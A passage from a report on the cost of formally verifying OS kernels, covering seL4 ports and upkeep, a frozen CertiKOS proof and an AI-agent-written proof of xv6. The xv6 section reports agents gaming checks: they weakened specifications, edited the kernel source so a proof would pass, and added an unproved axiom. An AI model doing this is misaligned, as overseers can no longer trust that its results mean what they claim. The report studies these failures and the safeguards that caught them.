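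Splitting an existing proof is slow, though. McInerney (2024), in *seL4 verification*, reported that the team had finished the invariants and was working on the refinement proofs. The seL4 repository history shows that this work was still going on in July 2025. Where the developers have not yet separated the proofs, they maintain several similar copies. Kolanski, Andronick and Klein (2022), in *seL4 verification roadmap*, point out that any change to the kernel code requires updating the proofs for every verified configuration.

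### When the developers finished each port

The table gives the dates for the three main properties and the funders that Kolanski and colleagues list. "None" means that seL4's developers do not list such a proof.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | July 2009 | 2011 | by 2014 | NICTA, DARPA, US Army, AOARD |
| x86-64 | between 2016 and 2020 | None | None | DARPA |
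| RISC-V (64-bit) | 2020 | July 2021 | December 2021 | HENSOLDT Cyber, UNSW |
| 64-bit Arm | April 2024 | April 2025 | August 2026 | NCSC |

NICTA was an Australian research centre, DARPA is the US military's research agency, and AOARD is the US Air Force's research office for Asia. HENSOLDT Cyber is a German security company, UNSW is a university in Sydney, and NCSC is Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The funders in the first row paid for work on 32-bit Arm both with and without hypervisor features.

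In April 2016, Klein still listed the x86-64 proof as future work. The developers finished it before the RISC-V proof, then added the remaining RISC-V proofs fairly quickly. microkerneldude's *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (2021) says that by then only the 32-bit Arm version had stronger assurance than the RISC-V version. The RISC-V confidentiality proof followed on 2 December, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* (2021).

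The port to 64-bit Arm has the clearest record. In June 2022, Trustworthy Systems (2022) announced that NCSC would fund its research and that part of the money would go to Proofcraft for this port. Later that year, Kolanski and colleagues had funding for the invariants but still needed money for both refinements and everything that builds on them. Proofcraft announced the functional correctness proof on 1 April 2024 and the integrity proof on 29 April 2025, about a month later than McInerney had forecast. It completed the confidentiality proof on 21 August 2026, again with NCSC's support. Proofcraft has also begun the proof about setting up a system at start-up.

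These dates are a poor measure of how much work each step took. The gap between the integrity and confidentiality proofs was about 16 months on 64-bit Arm and only five on RISC-V, but during those 16 months Proofcraft was also working on MCS, multicore support and new boards.

The 2014 figures for 32-bit Arm are not a reliable guide either. Almost half of the effort for confidentiality went into removing choices from the abstract specification. Later ports share much of that specification, so they presumably did not have to repeat most of this work.

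A port may also lack some of the proofs available on other hardware. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists functional correctness for x86-64 but no proof of the fast path for messages. On RISC-V, the fast-path proof is in progress. The page lists a binary proof only for 32-bit Arm. microkerneldude also reported one for RISC-V in 2021, and the page does not explain the difference. No configuration has a proof covering the kernel's start-up code or the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach.

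### Moving to a new board

seL4 used to need separate proof work for different boards, even if they had the same processor. The board determines which devices are present and the address ranges for devices and memory. The proofs depended on these details in many places, so even a simple change required a verification expert.

DARPA's PROVERS programme is paying Proofcraft to reduce this dependence on experts. In the seL4 Summit 2025 abstracts, Klein explains that when the work began, seL4 ran on 29 boards but the proofs held for only five. Within a year, the share of the 22 Arm boards with a proof rose from 13 to 90 percent, or from three boards to about 20. The developers also added one new board without any work from proof engineers.

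They did this largely by replacing fixed values with parameters. seL4's *Commit Graph*, a history of changes to the proofs, includes an early example. In December 2021, Kolanski changed proofs that relied on a particular number of scheduling domains so that they would work for any number that fits in 8 bits. A proof like this holds for every configuration that meets its conditions.

Klein describes the new board as having "zero verification cost". That figure applies only to adding one more board once the proofs are general. He does not say how much work it took to generalise them.

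AWS has more control over this problem than the seL4 developers do, because it designs both the Nitro Isolation Engine and the Graviton5 processor on which the engine launched. The seL4 developers depend on hardware that other companies make and discontinue.

### How new features multiply the ports

A proof of a new feature on one processor still has to be moved to the others. Proofcraft is now moving the MCS proof from RISC-V to 64-bit Arm, with funding from PROVERS.

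Until MCS replaces the older kernel, the developers must keep two kernels verified. Kolanski and colleagues explain that it is hard to apply improvements in the proof framework to the MCS proofs without doing the work twice. They plan to make MCS the default once all the existing proofs also hold for it.

The proofs treat 32-bit Arm with hypervisor features, 32-bit Arm without them, 64-bit Arm, RISC-V and x86-64 as five separate processor variants. Proving the three main properties for every variant, both with and without MCS, would require 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 results. By August 2026, the developers had announced 12 of them, 11 without MCS and one with it. Users may never need all 30, and each additional result takes less work because parts of the proofs are shared. Still, adding a single feature to the kernel can create years of further proof work.

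For multicore machines, the developers have chosen a design that should let them reuse much of the existing proof. In this design, called a static multikernel, each core runs its own instance of seL4, but an application can still use several cores. This avoids having several cores change the same kernel data, which was a central difficulty in the CertiKOS proof. Germany's Cyberagentur, a government agency that funds cybersecurity research, is paying for the work. Proofcraft is doing it with Kry10, a company whose operating system runs on seL4.

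The static design may be too rigid for large servers. Neutrality is developing a cloud hypervisor called Atoll on seL4 and wants to use it on machines with hundreds of cores and terabytes of memory. In the 2025 summit abstracts, its developer David Cock writes that some limitations of the design are easy to work around, while others may require changes to seL4. Those changes would also need proofs.

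### New versions of Isabelle

Proofs also need repairs when the proof assistant changes. A new version of Isabelle may rename a theorem, or its automatic methods may search differently and fail to finish a proof they used to complete. The statement is still true, but someone has to find out why the old proof fails.

Isabelle has one or two releases a year, so a four-year project may face four to eight significant updates. Bourke and colleagues describe two ways of handling them. The seL4 team updated its proofs about once a year. The Verisoft project stayed with the 2005 version and set aside money to add important features from later releases to it. Bourke and colleagues consider Verisoft's approach a good choice for a project with a fixed end date, but think regular updates are better for a proof that people will maintain for a long time.

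Changes to Isabelle can break tools as well as proofs. The seL4 team wrote a program called Levity, which moved lemmas to where they would be most reusable in the proof. Levity relied on Isabelle's internals. When the team prepared to publish a version for the latest Isabelle, those internals had changed so much that several essential features were no longer available. The developers had to rewrite the program.

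These updates have continued. According to seL4's *Releases*, on 31 October 2022 the developers published an edition of their main tools for reasoning about C code that worked with Isabelle2021-1. The next edition was for Isabelle2023, and seL4's *AutoCorres 1.12 and C-Parser 1.22*, from around October 2025, moved the tools to Isabelle2025. Nipkow, Paulson and colleagues released Isabelle2026 in October 2026, and it again changes the libraries and automation, according to their *Isabelle*.

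For each kernel release, the seL4 developers record the matching version of the proofs and the version of Isabelle that can check them. This lets someone check an old proof without updating it, if that version of Isabelle still runs. However, seL4's *Release Process* does not guarantee maintenance for earlier releases.

### Compilers, old boards and checking time

The proof about seL4's C code assumes that the compiler is correct, so a new compiler does not affect it. The binary proof is about particular machine code, so anyone who changes the compiler, or even its settings, has to run the check again, and the tools may not be able to match every function to the C code.

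seL4's *Remove support for boards that are out of production* proposes dropping boards that are no longer on sale, because every additional board makes the automatic tests take longer and some of the project's test boards have failed and cannot be replaced. Dropping these boards would also let the developers remove code that exists only to support them.

Some boards have proofs in separate branches. According to seL4's *platform branches*, an automatic process regularly combines each branch with the latest changes to the main proof. If the changes conflict, someone has to resolve them by hand and check the result. Until then, the branch stays at the last version that worked, and the proof for that board falls behind the main one.

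A fairly ordinary computer can check the proofs. An older guide in the seL4 repository recommends about 16 GB of memory for the proofs about C code and says that up to about eight cores are useful. The main burden is waiting hours for the result, and each new processor or configuration adds another set of proofs to check.

### The people who can repair the proof

By 2012, the seL4 proof contained 95,000 lemmas, of which people had stated 22,000 and tools had generated the rest. Bourke and colleagues write that nobody can understand every detail of a proof this large at any one time. A new team member has to find the relevant definitions and theorems among about 500 files before proving anything useful.

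Someone who knows both kernels and Isabelle still can't start repairing the proof quickly, because they must first learn their way around it. Klein's 2016 slides quote a colleague who considered Isabelle easy to learn and microkernels "not too bad", but found the half-million lines of proof hard to navigate.

Bourke and colleagues recommend giving each new proof engineer a mentor and good documentation of the main ideas. The team also built a search engine for its theorems and a tool that warns people when they are about to prove an existing theorem. Even so, people proved the same facts more than once, and removing the duplicates later became part of maintenance.

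Maintenance started long before the original project was over. Bourke and colleagues plot the length of one part of the seL4 proof over time. It grew rapidly at first, then went through bursts of work on new features and simplifications, followed by a long phase of small changes. They conclude that maintenance eventually becomes the main activity, though they do not give the effort in person-years. Up to six people worked on this part in the same month, including during maintenance.

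### Who has kept the seL4 proofs alive

Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the seL4 proofs, has changed employers twice. The original team worked at NICTA, which the Australian government funded. By 2016 the group belonged to Data61, part of Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, and it stayed there until 2021. It is now part of UNSW. Leaders of the verification work founded a separate company, Proofcraft, on 14 April 2021. Klein's changes in the seL4 repository carry first a Data61 email address and later a Proofcraft one.

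The code and proofs became open source on 29 July 2014, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, so Proofcraft could continue working on them after its founders left Data61. The foundation, which brings together companies, universities and public bodies that use or develop seL4, helped to fund the MCS proof, along with HENSOLDT Cyber and the US Department of Homeland Security.

Most of the recorded funding was for something new, such as a processor, a security property or a feature. The 2022 roadmap does not list routine upkeep separately, so other projects presumably paid for much of it. NCSC came closest to funding upkeep itself. When it joined the foundation in 2022, its technical director, Ian Levy, said that NCSC supported the "long-term stability" of the seL4 ecosystem.

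This arrangement depends on a steady supply of new projects. If funders decided that seL4 had all the features they needed, someone would still have to pay proof engineers to keep the proofs working as Isabelle changes.

### What happens to a proof that stays frozen

The developers of the multicore CertiKOS kernel, mC2, preserved its proof as a snapshot. In 2018 they prepared an artifact, a package that lets other researchers check a paper's results. Its instructions specify version 8.4 of Coq (now called Rocq), a series that dates from 2012. The developers also supplied a virtual machine with Ubuntu 16.04 and the right tools installed.

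The smaller of the package's two versions contains the framework and two examples, and checking it takes just under five hours on an eight-core computer with 32 GB of memory. The developers recommend this version because checking the full kernel takes much longer. They ask anyone who wants the complete source packages to contact them.

The theorem in such a snapshot still holds for that version of the kernel under the same assumptions, and Coq 8.4 should still accept the proof, as it did in 2018, if the old software still runs. The theorem does not cover later versions of the kernel or processor features outside its hardware model.

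Changing mC2 would be harder. A new team could keep using the old version of Coq, without the improvements in later ones, or it could first bring the proofs up to date. That would mean making all the missed updates at once, across the 95,000 lines of concurrency work and the modified CompCert compiler, probably without help from the people who wrote the proof.

The seL4 proofs have been updated regularly. RepositoryStats' *seL4 / l4v*, a count from around October 2024, shows 5,800 changes since the repository opened in 2014, the latest made nine days before the count. That averages more than ten changes a week over ten years, for a kernel with about 10,000 lines of code.

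## How much did AI agents cut the cost of proving the xv6 kernel?

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the xv6 kernel in 102 days, with AI agents writing the proofs. Even if both worked on it every day, that is less than one person-year, compared with about 4 for CertiKOS and 20 for seL4, though the proofs of the three kernels cover different things. The agents cost under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the rent for several cloud machines. The same AI use would have cost far more at list prices.

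### What the theorem covers

xv6 is a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It provides processes, pipes and a file system, and runs on several cores at once. Its developers did not design it for verification, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little apart from fixing bugs and removing some debugging features for students.

The theorem is about a model of a complete RISC-V computer, with several cores, shared memory, a disk, a serial console and a power supply that can fail at any moment. Whenever the computer powers on, its memory contains the exact bytes of the compiled kernel. The first time, its disk contains the exact bytes of xv6's initial file system. Every possible execution from there preserves the kernel's invariants. It follows that ordinary programs can't corrupt the kernel, that the file system stays consistent through crashes, and that the kernel's checks on its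 own data never fail. (The kernel can still halt on purpose when it runs out of certain resources.)

Power failures show how much detail this involves. Saving a file can change several blocks on the disk, and a failure halfway through must not leave some of them changed and others not. xv6 therefore works in three steps:

```
1.  write the new blocks to a log
2.  write a header that lists them
3.  copy the blocks to their final places
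```

When xv6 restarts after a power failure, it ignores the log if step 2 was incomplete, and otherwise does step 3 again. A block consists of two disk sectors, so a power failure can leave it half written. But the header takes up only the first 124 bytes of its block, so it fits into one sector, and the model assumes that a disk writes a sector completely or not at all. After a crash, the header is therefore either entirely old or entirely new.

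The theorem also has to hold for any program a user might run, so the proof considers every instruction the program could execute and shows that the program either stays within its own memory or passes control to the kernel at the right address. While working on this, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that a RISC-V instruction lets an ordinary program put a core to sleep. This is harmless, because the next timer interrupt returns control to the kernel, but they had to change an invariant to allow for it.

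The first version of their paper, from September 2026, covered the kernel and reported 77 days of work. By the October revision, they had also proved a theorem about what a user sees on the console. If someone types `echo hello world`, the console shows those words or one of a few permitted error messages. The proof covers the kernel, the shell and the other programs involved, and allows for commands that write to files, pipelines, and any number of power failures. If a user overwrites the shell with something else, the console theorem no longer applies, but the kernel's guarantees still do.

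To check what the console theorem means, a reader needs 4,627 lines of definitions and the 21,212-line RISC-V model. Rocq checks everything else.

### How the authors and the agents divided the work

The agents were sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Up to eight sessions ran at once, each on its own copy of the files. Each session ran Rocq to check a proof and tried again if Rocq rejected it. For large changes, Anthropic's Fable model planned the work and gave well-defined tasks to agents running the less capable Opus and Sonnet models.

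Kaashoek and Zeldovich decided what to prove and which concepts to use. The agents were poor at choosing these concepts. In the file system, for example, the agents first described every operation by its effect on the bytes in disk blocks. The specifications became very long, and small changes broke them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made the agents introduce abstract files and directories instead, after which they could finish the proofs. The agents were also not good at working out which lock protects which data, but they could do the concurrency proofs once the two researchers had settled that.

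The authors did not have to read the proofs, and they could be less careful about the specifications of individual functions. The final theorem depends on these specifications being compatible, so if one is too weak to prove another function correct, Rocq rejects the final proof. Early in the project, agents sometimes weakened a function's specification to make its proof easier. The authors then put each specification and each proof in a separate file, which made it clear to the agents which files they could change.

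Half of the authors' prompts had 13 words or fewer, and a typical one was "finish the consoleintr proof". In the long ones, the authors were usually making a design decision, either telling an agent which abstraction to use or rejecting one it had proposed.

### How much human time the proof took

The authors took the following figures from their Claude Code records. About 9 percent of the sessions are missing, because the program deletes old records by default, so the true figures for prompts, agent time and tokens are somewhat higher. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

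| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 102 days |
| Prompts typed by the authors | 6,058 |
| Words in those prompts | 160,091 |
| Agent time, added up over all sessions | 2,153 hours |
| Time with at least one session active | 1,272 hours |
| Output tokens | 235.3 million |
| Input tokens | 174.3 billion |

The agent time includes waiting for Rocq, which took up a substantial part of it.

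Nobody recorded the authors' hours, but we can put limits on them. The upper limit is 204 person-days, if two people worked every day for 102 days, or 0.93 person-years at 220 working days a year. The lower limit is about 67 hours, the time it takes to type 160,091 words at 40 words a minute, not counting reading and thinking. If each prompt needed five minutes of attention, the total would be about 500 hours, or a little under 0.3 person-years.

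The upper limit is safer for comparing xv6 with other projects. The 102 days include building the logical framework, so the fair comparison is with the seL4 total that includes tools and libraries, 20.5 person-years. The xv6 proof took at most 1/22 of that. It took less than a quarter of the time CertiKOS took, which also runs on several cores and is about the same size. The xv6 kernel alone took 77 days, or at most 0.7 person-years.

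The agents may not deserve all the credit for this. Kaashoek is one of the developers of xv6, and he and his coauthor had already worked on several verified file systems. They also started with an existing RISC-V model and with Iris, a mature logic for concurrent programs. A team without that background would presumably need longer. But Kaashoek and his coauthor think a proof this detailed would have been impractical to write by hand, so there may be no realistic human-only project to compare this one with.

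### What the tokens would cost at list prices

The authors paid a fixed monthly price for several Anthropic subscriptions. A company that paid per token would have a much larger bill. The table shows what the recorded tokens would cost at Anthropic's list prices for Opus 5 (*Claude Model Pricing*), Fable 5 (*Pricing*) and the newest model (*Claude Fable 5.2*). Most of the input is cached, meaning the model has recently processed the same text, and Anthropic charges less for the model to read it again.

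| | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 235.3 million tokens | $5,900 | $11,800 | $9,400 |
| Cached input, 171.8 billion | $85,900 | $171,800 | $34,400 |
| Other input, 2.5 billion | $12,500 | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total** | **$104,000** | **$209,000** | **$64,000** |

The project used a mixture of models, so the bill would probably have been between $104,000 and $209,000, or somewhat less if Sonnet did a lot of the work. That is roughly 35 to 70 times what the project paid. More than 80 percent of the estimated bill is for cached input, because an agent rereads its long history at every step. Cached input costs only a fifth as much with Fable 5.2 as with Fable 5, which accounts for most of the difference between their totals. The last column is based on the assumption that the newer model would use the same number of tokens.

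Even with tokens at list price, the xv6 proof was much cheaper than seL4's. At the seL4 team's 2014 rate of about $139,000 per person-year, the 0.93 person-years of work on xv6 cost $129,000. Adding the tokens brings the total to between $233,000 and $338,000, or about $35 to $51 per line of code. On the same basis, seL4's correctness proof cost about $330 per line, not counting the work of writing the kernel. The xv6 figures leave out the rented machines, for which the paper gives no price. Using today's salaries would probably widen the gap, since labour makes up all of seL4's figure and only part of xv6's.

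### Why the ratio of proof to code rose

xv6 has a far higher ratio of proof to code than any system in Heiser's comparison, where seL4 had the highest at 19:1. The exact ratio for xv6 depends on which lines count as proof.

| Lines counted | Lines of Rocq | Lines per line of kernel code |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,597,440 | 240 |
| Lines that agents wrote | 1,266,274 | 190 |
| Lines about the xv6 kernel | 724,667 | 109 |

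The second row leaves out 331,166 lines that tools generated, including the processor model and a copy of the kernel's bytes. Most of what the third row also leaves out is the general framework and the proofs about the shell and other programs. The third row is the most comparable to seL4's 19:1 ratio, but it still includes 85,030 lines of function specifications. Without them, the ratio is 96:1.

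One reason for the high ratio is that the proof covers compiled instructions. For example, xv6 divides a number by 360, and the compiler replaces the slow division with a shift and a multiplication by a large constant. This gives the right answer only if the number is an exact multiple of 360, so the proof has to show that it always is. A proof about the C code would only have to handle an ordinary division. The xv6 proof also covers interrupts, address translation and power failures in great detail.

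The agents' style also made the proof longer. People who use Rocq rely on commands that search for a proof automatically, which saves writing but can be slow to check. The agents often spelled out the steps instead so that Rocq could check them faster. Faster checking wouldn't be worth the extra lines if a person had to write and maintain them, but here they took very little of the researchers' time.

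At the seL4 team's rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year, the lines that agents wrote would have taken about 127 person-years. They actually took under one, so the length of an AI-written proof is almost useless for estimating the human work behind it.

### Re-proving xv6 after changes

The proof is about the compiled kernel, so even a small edit to the source can break many parts of the proof. During the project, the proof was updated 26 times to match a new version of the source. 25 of these updates could be measured, from the prompt requesting the change to the finished result.

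| Updates to the xv6 source | |
|---|---|
| Median agent time | 35 minutes |
| Median number of prompts | 2 |
| Shortest | 2 minutes |
| Longest | 12.2 hours |
| Total for 25 updates | 39.5 hours, 157 prompts |
| Share of all agent time | 1.8 percent |

The median update changed 2,822 lines of agent-written specifications and proofs, and far more generated lines. Most of the changes were mechanical, such as replacing an old address with a new one. The authors had the agents write scripts for these changes and refer to addresses by name wherever possible. In the longest update, a new check in the C code also required a change to a specification, and most of the kernel's addresses moved at the same time.

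For seL4, even a small local optimisation took two or three days of proof work. This suggests that agents saved a lot of work, but the changes may not be comparable. The paper does not list the 26 updates, and none seems to have been as disruptive as adding reply capabilities to seL4. The updates also all took place within a few months, while the people who had designed the proof were still working on it, so the figures don't show how agents would cope with a proof that has been neglected for years.

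Three updates to the official RISC-V model took 10.9, 1.7 and 0.8 hours of agent time. The 10.9-hour update fixed the bug that let one core restore a page-table entry that another core had just cleared. It required changes to the page-table proofs and brought in several unrelated changes to the model.

The official model describes only the processor cores, so the researchers wrote their own models of memory and devices. These models also changed, but the researchers do not list that work separately. They ran 77 tests on their model, an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences. In the most serious, their disk model carried out requests in order, while the emulator could reorder them. Correcting this meant changing the disk driver's invariant and the proofs that relied on it.

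A change to the memory model caused more trouble. In the original model, every core saw each write immediately. In the more realistic model that replaced it, a core's writes can reach the others late. An agent adapting the proof of the disk cache spent about two days revising its design and finding new problems. The authors then had two other agents review the design, over about ten rounds of back and forth in a few hours. After that, the first agent finished the proof in about two hours.

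The researchers report that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the work, because so many other files depended on them. While proving the console theorem, they kept finding system call specifications that were too weak. They had to strengthen these one at a time, and each round took around an hour. The 1.8 percent for source updates therefore leaves out much of the work of changing the proof.

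### The port to Lean

After the Rocq proof was finished, an agent translated the whole development into Lean, another proof assistant. The translation needed some supervision, but far less than the original work. The Lean version has about half as many lines of proof, which would roughly halve the proof-to-code ratio without any change to the kernel or the theorem. Lean also checks the proof about five times faster than Rocq, whose full build takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

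When one author switched the project to Lean, the other noticed little besides the change in speed. They discussed invariants and specifications with the agents and rarely dealt with the syntax of either language themselves.

Translation by agents could make a proof less dependent on one tool. The mC2 proof, for example, still requires an old version of Coq. If an agent can translate a proof of more than a million lines into another language, it should often be able to update an old proof to a newer version of the same tool. Nobody has shown this for mC2, though, and the xv6 agents had recent design notes and the original authors to help them.

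The translation also revealed a bug in the tool that converts the official RISC-V model into Lean. In a condition of the form "A and B", the processor should not evaluate B if A is false, but the Lean version evaluated both, which could matter if evaluating B changed something. The authors corrected the tool.

### Where the agents failed

Several times, an agent worked for days, adding lemmas, cases and specifications without getting closer to a proof. For example, when asked to prove that the kernel is safe whatever program a user runs, an agent began listing the instructions the program might execute and the memory contents it might have. In these cases, the authors concluded that they had not understood the problem well enough when they set the task. They stopped the agent, discarded its work and wrote a more precise goal. Three of the hardest parts of the proof took three attempts each.

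These failures wasted time but could not produce a false theorem. A second kind of failure was more dangerous. xv6 keeps a record called an inode for each file, and an agent had to prove that no other process could interfere with an inode while the kernel was allocating it to a new file. It couldn't, because the kernel had a bug. When a process closed a deleted file, the kernel worked in this order:

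```
mark the inode as free on the disk
release all locks
give up its own reference to the inode
```

Between the first and last steps, another process could create a file and receive the same inode. If that process then deleted the file, the kernel would not free the inode, because the first process still had a reference to it. The first process would not free the inode either, because it had already done so once, so the inode would be lost until the next reboot.

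The agent did not find this bug. On one attempt, it changed the xv6 source code so that the proof would succeed. The researchers noticed because agents could not send changes to the official version. On another attempt, it added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. An agent can complete any proof by assuming whatever is missing. The researchers caught the new axiom because they had set up an automatic report of every axiom behind the main theorem. They later found the bug, one of ten that the project uncovered in the kernel, and fixed it by changing the order of the steps.

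Neither Rocq nor the axiom report detected the third failure. For a time, the theorem about crashes assumed that the disk returned to its original contents whenever the computer restarted, so it proved nothing about recovering from a damaged disk. An agent had recorded this in a design document, but the authors had not read that far because the document contained so many minor details. They learned of it near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to archive the documents for finished work and it replied that crash safety was not finished.

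Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and that the difficulty moves to getting the specification right. The xv6 project supports both points. Rocq made it safe to leave more than a million lines unread, but it could not detect that the empty crash theorem was the wrong theorem, because that theorem also had a valid proof. The project team therefore still has to read the final theorem and its assumptions very carefully, and a count of prompts or hours does not capture that work.

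### Is this a cheaper seL4?

The xv6 and seL4 proofs each cover important things that the other leaves out.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores running kernel code | One | Several |
| Interrupts inside the kernel | Checked at a few points | Possible during system calls |
| Address-translation hardware | Assumed to work as expected | Modelled in detail |
| Devices that access memory directly | Excluded | Disk included |
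| File system in the kernel | No | Yes, including crashes |
| System calls always finish | Proved | Not proved |
| Confidentiality | Proved | Not proved |

*Why Change the Kernel When You Have seL4?* (Heiser, 2025) presents seL4's proofs as a chain from confidentiality, integrity and availability down to the binary code. The xv6 theorem starts from the binary and includes integrity, in that it protects the kernel and its processes from corruption, but it has no counterpart to confidentiality or availability. It does not rule out the kernel getting stuck forever. The xv6 proof requires every function to take locks in a fixed order, which should prevent one common kind of deadlock, but this is not part of the final theorem.

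Neither the xv6 proof nor seL4's 20.5 person-years covers confidentiality, which took seL4 a further 40.7 person-months, so leaving it out does not make the comparison unfair. The lack of a proof that system calls finish does favour xv6. But the xv6 figure also covers several cores, a file system and a much more detailed model of the hardware, none of which the seL4 team had to deal with. It is therefore hard to argue that the xv6 proof was cheaper only because it proved less.

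In April 2025, Heiser wrote in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* that he did not expect anything truly like seL4 to be "verified at significantly less cost anytime soon". His reasons were that a microkernel's invariants span the whole system, and that supposedly similar systems were less general or slower.

xv6 weakens the first part of this argument. Its file system also has an invariant about the whole system: the number stored with each file, its link count, must match the number of directory entries that point to the file. Checking this across the disk after every operation would make each proof very long. Kaashoek and Zeldovich instead gave each directory entry a token for the file it names. These tokens exist only in the proof. Deleting an entry returns its token, which justifies reducing the count by one, and the proof doesn't have to mention any other directory. At least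 some global invariants can therefore become local ones, if somebody finds the right way to express them. In this case, the authors did that and the agents filled in the details.

The second part is harder to judge. xv6 is a teaching kernel, and its developers valued simplicity over speed. It has no capabilities, so the proof did not have to handle seL4's hardest invariants. Heiser could reasonably reply that xv6 is one more system made easier to verify by doing less. In the abstract of a 2026 article on the Trustworthy Systems website, he still calls the breadth and depth of seL4's verification "unrivalled".

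He also thought SMT solvers had almost no chance of verifying something as complex as seL4 soon. The xv6 proof does not contradict this, because the agents wrote it in Rocq, a proof assistant. But he associated proof assistants with high cost and solvers with low cost because he assumed that people have to write whatever proofs a solver can't find. If agents write them, a proof assistant no longer has to be the expensive choice. A direct test of his doubt about cost would be to have agents verify a fast, capability-based microkernel, including its confidentiality, and to record how many hours people spent on it.

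## Which costs remain when AI writes the proofs?

The xv6 proof is a single project by two unusually experienced researchers, but other teams' results from 2026 show that AI can now write long proofs about many kinds of low-level code. People still have to state the theorem, model the machine, and check that an agent hasn't changed the theorem to make it easier to prove.

### Two early tests on seL4's own proofs

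Early in 2026, two groups tested AI on theorems from the seL4 proofs, using much weaker models than the ones that worked on xv6. In February, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, presented a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), small enough for an organisation to run on its own hardware. They built it from an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which they first used to explain individual steps of existing seL4 proofs and then trained on about 200,000 of the explained steps.

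In the test, the model received a theorem with the relevant definitions and lemmas, and had to write the whole proof without feedback from Isabelle. It proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67 percent). The best earlier result, by GPT-4, was 27.06 percent on a different set of 340 theorems. Zhang and colleagues kept the test theorems out of their training data, but seL4's proofs have been public since 2014, so the original Qwen model may already have been trained on some of them.

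*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, March 2026) reported a higher success rate with a step-by-step search. A small model suggested the next step of a proof, and Isabelle tried it. If the step failed, a program attempted to repair it, for example by replacing a nonexistent lemma with a similar existing one. Other tools looked for counterexamples so that the search could abandon hopeless attempts early. If the search got stuck, Isabelle's automatic prover, Sledgehammer, tried to finish the proof.

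This method proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark. An earlier system had proved 88 of the 1,077 theorems, or about 8 percent. When experts worked with the new system, their proof-writing effort fell by 71.1 percent on average.

General-purpose models did badly at the time. He and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro a theorem about swapping two capabilities. The human proof has three steps. Both models misused a proof command common in seL4, invented lemmas, and still failed after several rounds of error messages from Isabelle. By September, general-purpose agents had written the xv6 proof, so these success rates are an outdated measure of what AI can prove.

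The rates also don't measure all the work that a kernel proof takes. In both studies, the seL4 team had already worked out the theorems, the invariants and most of the supporting lemmas. A system that proves 77.6 percent of such theorems doesn't save 77.6 percent of the work, because the team also had to discover what to prove.

### 123 libraries and a messaging protocol

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a formal verification company. Nickolai Zeldovich, a coauthor, also worked on xv6, so the two projects are not entirely independent evidence.

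All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has a small entry point that passes an input to the library. The researchers turned these tests into theorems:

```
fuzz test:  on this input, the program exits normally
theorem:    on every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally
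```

The theorem rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks programmers put in the code). It covers 239 entry points and assumes a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that total over 100 times the length of the xv6 proof. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or 33 lines per instruction, according to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). The proof work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

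In November, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of agents that verified core protections of the Signal messaging protocol down to machine instructions. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the proof is over three million lines of Lean. Other reports give about twice as many, perhaps because they include tool-generated lines.

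Google DeepMind's verification of a compiled Signal test program took four weeks, according to Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Human experts decided what to prove, and people had to review only about 1 percent of the codebase. The test program is small: it sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the proof doesn't cover the whole Signal library.

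Neither target is much like a kernel. A fuzz test starts, handles one input and exits, while a kernel must preserve its invariants through any sequence of calls from hostile programs, often on several cores at once. The libraries are also separate from one another. If the effort to verify a connected system grows with the square of its size, 123 separate proofs take much less effort than one proof about a connected system of the same total size.

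The property is also weaker. A decompression library that always returned the wrong data would satisfy the no-crash theorem as long as it exited normally. OpenNET reports that Claude proved a stronger property for one piece of kernel code, showing that Linux's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard. But compression is a self-contained task that has little to do with isolating programs from each other. The October and November results show that AI can write proofs in enormous quantities, but xv6 is still the better evidence about kernels.

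### Modelling the machine

A proof about compiled code needs a formal model of the processor, and some processors are much harder to model than others. Anthropic and Theorem used RISC-V and a simple C library called musl, but most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm with glibc, a more complicated C library.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, illustrates the difference with strcmp, a standard function that compares two strings. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, including 4 branches. The version glibc selected for the project's x86 processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. Even a simple x86 program has to run this code, because glibc calls strcmp at startup.

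The companies Zellic and V12 started work in mid-September 2026 and by 30 October had published a model of x86 programs running under Linux and a proof about every run of one such program, from start to finish. With AI and expert guidance, building a usable model of a new processor can therefore take only weeks.

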